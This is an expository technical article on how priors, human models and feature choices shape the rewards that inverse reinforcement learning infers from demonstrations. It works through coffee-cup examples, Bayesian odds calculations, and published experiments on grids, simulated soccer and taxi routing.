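# Choosing structured priors over human goals for inverse reinforcement learning

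## Why does inferring goals from behaviour need a prior?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what they do. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions the person took in them. The output is a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action and formally represents the person's goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it.

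Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring goals from behaviour in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes later applications, including a helicopter controller built on an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and the prediction of taxi routes. A goal usually still applies after a small change in the surroundings, whereas copying the person's actions is simpler but can become useless.

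Many reward functions fit the same demonstrated behaviour equally well, so which one a learner settles on depends partly on assumptions its designers made before it saw any demonstrations. The best-known form of such an assumption is a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability. A structured prior also includes relations among goals, for example that people who share a kitchen tend to want similar things there.

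### The formal set-up

IRL normally describes the person's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state after each action), a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For someone carrying a cup, the state might be the cup's position and an action might be a small hand movement. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there.

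A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on.

The IRL problem is to find $R$ from demonstrations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses a four-state MDP to show that demonstrations can leave $R$ ambiguous. The observed policy keeps returning to one state, $s_1$, where the preferred action leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. From this policy, we could reasonably infer that the person values $s_1$ itself, or that they want to reach $s_2$, or $s_3$, and return to $s_1$ for another chance of getting there.

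### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. If the person always acts optimally, degeneracy has at least these sources:

- A constant reward fits any behaviour at all: if every outcome scores zero, then delivering the coffee, spilling it and leaving it in the kitchen are all optimal.
- Rescaling by a positive number changes no optimal choice: a person who loses 5 points for a wet laptop and 1 for a detour takes the same path as one who loses 50 and 10.
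- Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state: a bonus for picking the cup up, which the person forfeits on putting it down, changes no optimal choice either.

Potential shaping is the least obvious of these, and it works because the added terms cancel. Along a path that starts in $s_0$, each step adds a discounted $\Phi$ for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Over an endless path, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same whatever the person does.

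Even infinitely many demonstrations cannot distinguish between two reward functions that induce the same behaviour (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

Real people make mistakes, of course, and most IRL methods allow for that. They need a human model, an assumed link from a person's reward function to their behaviour. The usual choice, which Ramachandran and Amir brought into Bayesian IRL, treats the person as Boltzmann-rational:

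$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks high-value actions. When choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1, the person picks the better one half the time if $\beta = 0$, about 73% of the time if $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% of the time if $\beta = 5$.

Somewhat surprisingly, the mistakes carry information. A constant reward now predicts random choices, so purposeful behaviour counts against it. Rescaling becomes visible too, provided the learner knows $\beta$, because a person with ten times as much at stake slips less often. Potential shaping stays invisible. It shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between actions. (Adding one constant to every reward, in a task without an end, is a special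 case of shaping and stays invisible as well.)

Skalse and colleagues proved that this list is nearly complete. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average reward the same. Recent work finds the same limit in closely related noisy models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) derives the invariance to shaping for one such model, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result to continuous states and actions.

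The difference between two rewards that lead to the same behaviour matters only when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard models of human behaviour, the leftover ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but that this cannot be guaranteed in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues observe that when the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one explanation over another that fits equally well. This is a serious limitation, because the main reason to learn a goal instead of copying actions is to cope with new environments.

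### Bayes' rule and the coffee cup

Bayes' rule gives a systematic way to combine the demonstrations with what the designers assumed. For a set of demonstrations $D$,

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(R)$ is the prior, $P(D \mid R)$ is the likelihood, which comes from the human model, and $P(R \mid D)$ is the posterior, the probability of the reward function given the observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, so the likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

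Many robotics papers apply the Boltzmann formula to whole paths instead of single actions, so the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its total reward. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) used this version in a study where twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to a spot above a table. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) also opens with an example involving a cup and a laptop.

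In a simplified version with invented numbers, a person carries hot coffee across a table along a path that keeps the cup away from both a laptop and their own body. The learner considers three goals: "protect the laptop", "keep away from my body" and "take the shortest way". The observed path has probability 0.6 under each of the first two goals and 0.1 under the third.

With equal priors, each goal's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods, 1.3, which gives 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. Suppose instead that the designers believed people mostly worry about laptops, and set the priors at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The products of prior and likelihood are then 0.48, 0.06 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.55, gives posteriors of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 for the same path.

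| Goal | Probability of the path | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, priors 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | The same priors after ten more such paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the laptop | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Keep away from my body | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Take the shortest way | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | about 3 in 10 billion |

Ten more paths do a great deal of work on "take the shortest way" and none on the choice between laptop and body. To see why, divide Bayes' rule for one reward function by Bayes' rule for another. The awkward term $P(D)$ cancels:

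$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Each new path multiplies the odds of "protect the laptop" against "take the shortest way" by 0.6/0.1, or 6, so eleven paths multiply them by about 363 million. But each path multiplies the odds of "protect the laptop" against "keep away from my body" by 0.6/0.6, or 1, so those odds stay at their prior value of 8 to 1 however many paths are observed. The odds between any two reward functions stay at their prior value if both functions give every observation the same likelihood.

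Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour in the observed setting under the assumed human model. The laptop and body goals are equivalent only because of where things stand on the table, which is a weaker equivalence than that between two rewards that differ only by shaping. Suppose the laptop is moved to the far end and the person still holds the cup well away from their body, on a path with probability 0.6 under "keep away from my body" and only 0.1 under "protect the laptop". Observing one such path cuts the odds in favour of the laptop goal from 8 to 1 to 4 to 3, and observing a second reverses them to 9 to 2 in favour of the body goal. Resolving the ambiguity, where that is possible, therefore takes a different kind of observation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally, for a noisy human model, that demonstrations of the same reward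 under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant.

Merker and colleagues describe a case where the demonstrations fit a whole range of rewards equally well. Their reward is a weighted combination of features, which are measurable aspects of the situation such as distance from the laptop. Each feature also has its own $\beta$, which represents how much attention the person gave it. If the person ignored the laptop while demonstrating, that $\beta$ is close to zero, and any weight on laptop distance gives the data the same likelihood. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just busy keeping the cup upright. Its posterior over that weight, given the other weights, is therefore the same as its prior.

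### Doing without a prior

A robot that has to move cannot stop at reporting all the rewards that fit the behaviour. Skalse and colleagues do roughly that in their theoretical work, describing the ambiguity without adding assumptions until it disappears. Suppose the robot must carry the cup through a gap with the laptop on one side and the person on the other. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior's average reward. If both goals penalise closeness in the same way, odds of 8 to 1 for the laptop will tend to send the cup nearer to the person, while even odds will tend to send it down the middle. A very cautious planner could guard against the worst case over all the goals on its list without using their probabilities, but somebody would still have to choose which goals to list.

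Even equal priors carry an assumption, because they depend on how the designer divides up the goals. If the designer splits "keep away from my body" into "don't burn my hand" and "don't stain my shirt", each with likelihood 0.6, and gives all four goals the same prior, the laptop's posterior falls from 0.46 to 0.32. The two body goals together rise to 0.63, although nobody has learned anything new about the person.

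A method can depend on a prior even if its description never mentions probabilities. Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by using a heuristic that prefers, among the reward functions that fit, one that favours the observed policy over the alternatives by as much as possible. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that, when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, this algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior, one under which most rewards are probably close to zero. Because the prior was implicit, the algorithm's users had no occasion to ask whether they believed it.

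### Three places for assumptions

IRL researchers often use "prior" loosely for everything they assume before seeing data. This covers three kinds of assumption, which are worth separating because they fail in different ways.

The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions the learner can consider. In the coffee example it has three members. In the study by Bobu and colleagues it contained every weighting of three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. In one of their test cases the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a goal that no weighting of those features can express.

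The prior itself is the set of probabilities assigned to goals in that space. Formally, the space and the prior are one object, because leaving a goal out is the same as giving it a prior of zero. Suppose "protect the laptop" starts with a prior of one in a million and "take the shortest way" has all the rest. Each path like the observed one multiplies the odds in favour of the laptop by 6, so eight of them are enough to make it the more probable goal. A prior of zero would stay at zero however many paths were observed, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Data can therefore correct a designer who is too sceptical about a goal, as long as the data distinguish the goals, but not one who left the goal out. In practice, most zeros come from forgetting, as when a designer leaves the body off a list of features and so gives zero probability to the person caring about their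 own body.

The human model is a separate assumption, and it determines which rewards are behaviourally equivalent. Rescaling the reward is the clearest example. Behaviour can reveal the reward's scale if the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, but not if they are optimal or if $\beta$ is unknown. In the last case, as Bobu and colleagues note, multiplying all the weights by some number and dividing $\beta$ by the same number leaves every predicted probability unchanged. They fix the overall size of the weights to avoid this, which is another assumption, though a harmless one if only the relative importance of the features matters. If $\beta = 0$, the human model makes every path equally likely under every goal, so the posterior equals the prior whatever the person does.

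## How much does the answer change when only the distribution over rewards changes?

In experiments that change only the distribution over rewards and keep the candidate goals, human model and demonstrations fixed, the inferred reward function usually changes a great deal. The resulting behaviour sometimes hardly changes and sometimes gets much worse.

### The standard distributions

Ramachandran and Amir proposed five priors for rewards that depend only on the state. Four of them treat the states as independent, so the prior probability of a reward function is the product of the densities for each state. In the table, $r$ is the reward of one state, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed, $\sigma$ sets the spread, and $x = r/R_{\max}$.

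| Prior | Density for one state | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\frac{1}{2R_{\max}}$ between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ | Every reward within the limits is equally likely |
| Gaussian | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ | Most rewards are small and very large ones are extremely rare |
| Laplace | $\frac{1}{2\sigma}\, e^{-\lvert r\rvert/\sigma}$ | Few states matter, but those may matter a lot |
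| Beta | $\frac{1}{\pi R_{\max}\sqrt{x(1-x)}}$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$ | Most states are close to worthless or close to ideal |

(The Laplace density in the original paper integrates to 2, and the Beta density lacks its constant. Neither slip affects the posterior, because constant factors cancel.)

Suppose one reward function gives 4 points to the spot on the table where the coaster is, and another gives 1 point to each of four spots around it. Both fit the demonstrations equally well. The density of a Laplace prior depends on the sum of the absolute rewards, which is 4 in both cases, so the odds are even. The density of a Gaussian prior depends on the sum of squares, which is 16 for the coaster and 4 for the four spots, so with $\sigma = 1$ the odds are $e^6$, or about 400 to 1, in favour of spreading the reward out. Under a uniform prior, the odds are even if $R_{\max}$ is at least 4,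 but the coaster reward is impossible if $R_{\max}$ is 3.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the Beta prior for planning problems, in which most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones. But their formula is symmetric, so on average it puts half of all states in the upper half of the reward range. An asymmetric version would fit better. For instance, if $x$ is the reward as a fraction of the maximum, a density proportional to $x^{-0.9}(1-x)^{-0.1}$ gives an average reward of a tenth of the maximum.

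The fifth prior ties states together. It borrows the Ising model from physics, which describes magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to line up:

$$P(R) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')} R(s)R(s') - H\sum_s R(s)\Big)$$

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, $H$ shifts all rewards up or down, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prior is meant to favour similar rewards in neighbouring states, which requires a negative $J$ in the formula as printed. If two neighbours can each have a reward of 1 or −1, setting $J = 0.5$ multiplies the probability by 0.61 when they agree and by 1.65 when they disagree. Physicists usually write the formula with a plus sign, and anyone who copies the printed version and picks a positive $J$ gets a prior that favours different rewards in neighbouring states.

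Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a key or whether a door is locked, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. The Ising prior gave rewards significantly closer to the true ones than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

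The games suited the Ising prior, although Ramachandran and Amir did not draw the rewards from an Ising distribution. They filled the dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and they chose the prior because a locked door, for example, makes no difference to the value of picking up a treasure chest. If the reward depends on only two of ten facts, then eight of each state's ten neighbours have exactly the same reward as that state. The result is good evidence that a true assumption about structure helps, but it does not show how much a false one would hurt.

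A merely vague prior did less harm in their main comparison. They drew the true rewards from a Gaussian and gave the learner a uniform prior, but its estimates were still closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

### Priors inside other algorithms

Ramachandran and Amir found an implicit Laplace prior in Ng and Russell's algorithm. The algorithm subtracts a penalty of $\lambda\sum_s \lvert R(s)\rvert$ to keep the rewards simple. The logarithm of the Laplace prior, summed over states, is $-\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_s \lvert R(s)\rvert$ plus a constant, which has the same form as the subtracted penalty. Raising $\lambda$ therefore amounts to a stronger belief that most states have rewards near zero.

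In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) extended the idea to five other algorithms. ("MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, the most probable reward function under the posterior.) Each algorithm maximises some measure of fit, in some cases minus a penalty. Taking the exponential turns the fit into a likelihood and the penalty into a prior, which is uniform if there is no penalty. Maximum margin planning, a method from robotics, has a Gaussian prior. Maximum entropy IRL, which assigns probabilities to whole paths, has a uniform prior, as does Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories. Their method for a fully known policy has a Laplace prior.

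Choi and Kim also measured the effect of changing only the prior. Their simulated expert moved around a 24-by-24 grid divided into regions, each with its own reward weight drawn from a Gaussian. The learner received ten paths of 50 steps each and used Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood with either a uniform prior or the Gaussian that had generated the weights. Replacing the uniform prior with the Gaussian cut the distance between the learned and true weights from 13.87 to 2.40 with 576 regions, and from 4.45 to 0.83 with 36 regions.

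The effect on behaviour was much smaller. Choi and Kim planned with each learned reward and measured how much value the resulting policy lost under the true reward. With 576 regions, the loss fell from 1.06 to 0.40. With 36 regions, it rose from 0.13 to 0.16, so the correct prior gave no benefit. The effect was smaller partly because a Gaussian prior pulls the weights towards zero, which brings them closer to the true ones, but rescaling the weights doesn't change the best policy. The planner also worked in the same grid as the expert, where differences between rewards that explain the expert's behaviour equally well do little harm.

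Learned weights can be close to the true weights and still produce bad behaviour. In the 36-region grid, maximum margin planning came within 0.85 of the true weights but lost 10.74 in value. Choi and Kim attribute this to the small amount of training data.

The effect of a prior also depends on how the designer summarises the posterior. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, where the expert always heads right, towards a reward of 1, and ignores a reward of 0.1 at the left end. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, planning with the posterior's average reward made the agent head left from the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it did so from the two leftmost states. Planning with the most probable reward gave the right behaviour under both priors. The average includes many reward functions that fit the behaviour badly, so it can fall outside the set of rewards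 for which the expert's policy is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the average because the posterior often has several peaks, and the highest one may not represent the rest.

### A simulated soccer game

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, varied a prior's average and its correlations separately. They simulated soccer between two players, A and B, on a four-by-five grid. Players can move one square, stand still, or shoot if they have the ball. The chance of scoring depends on the square they shoot from. If both players land on the same square, the ball may change hands. The game has 800 states, given 20 positions for each player and two possibilities for who has the ball.

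The learner knows both players' complete policies, meaning what each of them does in all 800 states. It doesn't know where the goals are or how likely each player is to score from each square. The assumed human model is strict: each player follows a minimax policy, which guarantees the best result against the strongest possible reply. A reward function has likelihood 1 if the observed policies are minimax for it and 0 otherwise. The behaviour therefore rules out some reward functions, and the choice among the rest depends entirely on the prior. With a Gaussian prior of mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the most probable reward vector $r$ is the one that fits the behaviour and minimises

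$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)$$

This is the fitting reward closest to the designers' first guess, and $\Sigma$ defines "close".

Lin and colleagues tried three guesses for the mean. The weak mean gives a player 0.8 points for having the ball, wherever they are. The medium mean gives 1 point for having it anywhere in the end column that contains the goal, and 0.5 for any shot. The strong mean is the same, except that it gives the 1 point only in the two actual goal squares.

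They combined each mean with two covariance matrices. The weak one treats all rewards as independent. The strong one encodes the beliefs that a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands and that all actions other than shooting earn the same reward in a given state.

Lin and colleagues tested the learned rewards by having a third player, C, take A's place against B. B planned with the true rewards and C with the learned ones. They changed the probability of the ball switching hands from 0.6 to 0.4, 1 or 0, so C had to make a new plan instead of copying A. They ran 10,000 rounds in each condition and counted only the games that somebody won.

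| C's rewards | Error in shot probabilities | C's wins, exchange rate 0.4 | Exchange rate 1 | Exchange rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mean, independent | 0.4535 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium mean, independent | 0.2169 | 37.6% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong mean, independent | 0.2058 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 49.3% |
| Weak mean, correlated | 0.0671 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Medium mean, correlated | 0.0387 | 49.7% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
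| Strong mean, correlated | 0.0259 | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| True rewards | 0 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Random moves | none learned | 22.8% | 19.2% | 22.9% |

In the first row, the learner knew exactly how both players behave, but the rewards it inferred led to worse play than moving at random. C lost every decided game, while a player moving at random won about 23% of them. This is probably because a player who values possession for its own sake has no reason to score, since after a goal the game restarts and assigns the ball at random. Adding the correlations, while keeping the same poor guess about the mean, brought C level with B.

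The correlations helped so much because they let evidence from any one state correct the estimates in all the states linked to it. There are only 40 shot probabilities to learn, 20 for each player, but the independent prior treats a shot from square 8 with the opponent on square 12 as unrelated to the same shot with the opponent on square 13. The learner has to estimate each case separately, and its estimate stays at the initial guess wherever the behaviour doesn't determine the answer. The strong covariance matrix links all these cases. It penalizes moving the whole group of linked rewards away from the guess about as much as the independent prior penalizes moving a single reward, and it penalizes moving one without the others nearly 10,000 times as much.

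Lin and colleagues conclude that the covariance of a prior matters more than its mean. That is clearly right for this game, but the comparison was uneven. The strong covariance matrix encodes facts that are exactly true of the game, while even the strong mean is wrong about shooting, since it gives 0.5 points for a shot from anywhere. They did not test a false correlation, such as a belief that both players shoot equally well from the same square. The learner also saw exact policies instead of a sample of moves, and the result comes from one small simulated game.

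In a further test, the estimates of the shot probabilities got worse as the exchange rate fell, even with the best prior. When the ball rarely changes hands, dribbling all the way to the goal is safer than a long shot. At an exchange rate of 0.2, a dribble succeeds at least 41% of the time, so players never shoot from squares where the chance of scoring is 0.3 or 0.1, and their behaviour carries no information about shots from those squares.

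### Is a uniform prior neutral?

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that making every reward function equally likely is not neutral about behaviour, though a designer who knows nothing about the person might choose this prior hoping to avoid such trouble.

Their counterexample has two states, pictured here as rooms. The first room has one pastime and a door to the second room, which has two pastimes and no way back. The person is very patient, so only the long run counts. The four policies combine staying or leaving with either choice of pastime in the second room. If the reward of every action is uniform between −1 and 1, each of the three pastimes is equally likely to be the best, so the person leaves with probability 2/3. The two policies of leaving get 1/3 each and the two policies of staying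 get 1/6 each, instead of 1/4 each. The uniform prior favours leaving because the second room has more pastimes.

Rewards that depend only on the state, as in Ramachandran and Amir's work, can give a more extreme result. Suppose the person can stay in the current room or switch to the other at every step. Switching forever is optimal only if the two rooms have the same reward, which has probability zero under a uniform prior.

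Modeling people as noisy doesn't remove the problem. In a one-state example, choosing evenly between two actions gets about 1.5 times the prior weight of choosing them in a 1:2 ratio. Lazzati and Metelli find that, for people who act optimally, the uniform prior gives all deterministic policies equal weight when averaged over every possible set of dynamics, but a learner normally faces only one environment.

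They then construct priors that do give every policy equal weight in the environment where the person acts. Instead of limiting the rewards, they limit the value of each state and how much worse each action can be than the best one. The average of all the reward functions that fit the behaviour, which they call the reward centroid, then has a simple formula. If the person acts optimally, and there are $A$ possible actions, it is

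$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there} \\ 0 & \text{if the person visits } s \text{ and takes another action} \\ 1/A & \text{if the person never visits } s \end{cases}$$

The learned goal is to do what the person did. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a grid where the new environment reverses every arrow action. The resulting policy favoured repeating the demonstrated actions in the same squares, even though they now moved the agent the opposite way. This is a sensible fallback for a learner with no other information, and Lazzati and Metelli present it as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about what people want. But it gives up most of the advantage of inferring goals over copying actions. To conclude that the person wanted to reach the right-hand side of the grid, a learner needs a prior that favours goals about places over goals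 about actions.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that even this prior, which is balanced across policies in the environment it was built for, can favour some policies over others in a new one. In their two-state counterexample, one setting of the limits gives two policies one third and two thirds of the weight instead of half each.

### When can demonstrations overrule the prior?

More demonstrations in the same environment don't help distinguish between rewards that fit equally well. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that methods scaled to real-world settings generally return a single reward function. A posterior over rewards, by contrast, at least shows where more data would be useful.

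The useful data come from watching the same person under different dynamics. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the earlier result of Cao and colleagues into a test that a designer can run. Their human model is a close relative of the Boltzmann one: the person maximises reward but also likes to keep their choices varied, to a degree $\lambda$. If the person follows policy $\pi$ in an environment with transition function $T$, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

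$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. One environment therefore leaves one free number per state, and a prior has to fill in all of them.

A second environment gives a second formula of this kind, with its own policy, dynamics and free numbers. Both formulas must give the same reward, so setting them equal for every state and action produces a system of linear equations in $2\lvert S\rvert$ unknowns, where $\lvert S\rvert$ is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to an added constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank $2\lvert S\rvert - 1$, meaning that the equations leave only one number undetermined.

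The condition is often easy to meet. In a grid with 100 squares, observing two experts was enough when one's moves went astray with probability 0.4 and the other's with probability 0.2. Changing only the discount factor also worked. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. When the condition is met, the human model is right and the policies are known exactly, any prior that doesn't exclude the true reward gives the same answer, apart from the constant.

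In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that a learner with complete freedom to choose the environment's dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. They also show that when the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

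Some ambiguities about the reward remain however many environments the learner observes the person in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for every problem in which part of the state changes regardless of what the person does, as the weather and the stock market do for most people. For example, adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward never affects what the person does, because they can't make the sun shine. The bonus does no harm unless the learner one day gains control over something that the person could not influence.

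For this reason, a learner may not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues give a second, weaker condition, under which every reward that fits the observed environments also leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new one. They tested it on a grid with wind that the agent cannot control. The reward was never identifiable, but after observing four experts under different wind patterns, the learner could plan optimally for any other pattern.

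In practice, different environments may not be available. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe identification as a challenge that IRL shares with economics, where researchers infer preferences to predict the effects of new policies. For example, Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Economists had to infer drivers' preferences from their behaviour under high taxes, then predict what they would do under low ones. These predictions depend partly on what the economists assumed about preferences.

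Rolland and colleagues also studied an economic model in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of its decisions. Observing the firm under two levels of fluctuation gave a matrix of rank 552, but identifying the reward required a rank of 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same observations determined it exactly.

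## What does a choice of features commit the learner to?

Most IRL methods make the reward depend only on a list of features. This commits the learner to treating any two situations with the same feature values as equally good. If the list leaves out something the person cares about, the learner will attribute its effects on the person's behavior to whichever listed feature varies with it.

### Matching feature counts

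Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features:

$$R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. In a driving task, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second might record whether it is in the middle lane.

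Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. Because the reward is linear, the value of the policy is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Now suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose totals are within $\varepsilon$ of those of the expert's policy, $\pi_E$. Then

$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

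This holds for every allowed $w$, so the learner can do about as well as the expert without finding out which weights are right.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm chooses the weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to those already found, and repeats until no weights give the expert a margin above $\varepsilon$.

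In their driving simulator, the learner reproduced each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all the other cars. The learned policy collided about as often as the driver did, but the learned weight on collisions was slightly positive, as if the driver had a mild preference for colliding.

Many different policies can have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng did not say which to prefer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's average totals and is otherwise as close to random as possible. If $f_\zeta$ is the feature total of path $\zeta$, this distribution is

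$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(w\cdot f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(w\cdot f_{\zeta'})}$$

when actions have predictable results. This is the Boltzmann model for whole paths, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. Fitting it is intuitive: if the expert's paths contain more of a feature than the model predicts, the learner raises that feature's weight. At the best fit the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

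Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then fitted their model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the others. They described each route with 22 features: the miles driven by road type, by speed level and by number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. On average, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. But the model always gives two routes with the same 22 totals the same probability. If drivers avoided a street because of its potholes, no weighting of these features could express that.

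### When a feature is missing

The guarantee covers only the part of the reward that the features can express. Abbeel and Ng allow for a leftover part $e(s)$, so that $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) + e(s)$, and note that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest absolute value of $e$. The constant of proportionality can be large. Each policy can accumulate up to $\max|e|/(1-\gamma)$ of leftover reward, so the total rewards of two policies with identical feature totals can differ by up to twice that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, the difference can be 200 times $\max|e|$.

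A missing feature causes more trouble when the learner uses its weights in a new environment, where it has no expert totals to match. Suppose the person carrying coffee cares only about keeping the cup away from their body, but the learner's only feature is distance from the laptop. We standardise both distances, so each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the possible paths. The true reward is $1\times b$, where $b$ is a path's distance from the body. The laptop sits right in front of the person, so a path's distance from the laptop, $l$, has a correlation of 0.8 with $b$.

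A real IRL learner sees choices, not rewards, but a least-squares fit of the reward shows the direction of the error:

$$\hat w_{\text{laptop}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(l,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(l)} = 0.8$$

The learner concludes that the person is protecting the laptop. The fit looks respectable because it explains 64% of the variance in the true reward, and more demonstrations at the same table only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. In general, the laptop's fitted weight is its true weight plus 0.8 times the body's true weight, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

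Now move the laptop, and let the robot choose a path two standard deviations further from it than average. The learned reward is always $0.8\times 2 = 1.6$. If the two distances have a linear relation, the true reward depends on their new correlation:

| Where the laptop is | Correlation of the two distances | Learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the person | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
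| Off to one side | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| At the far end of the table | −0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

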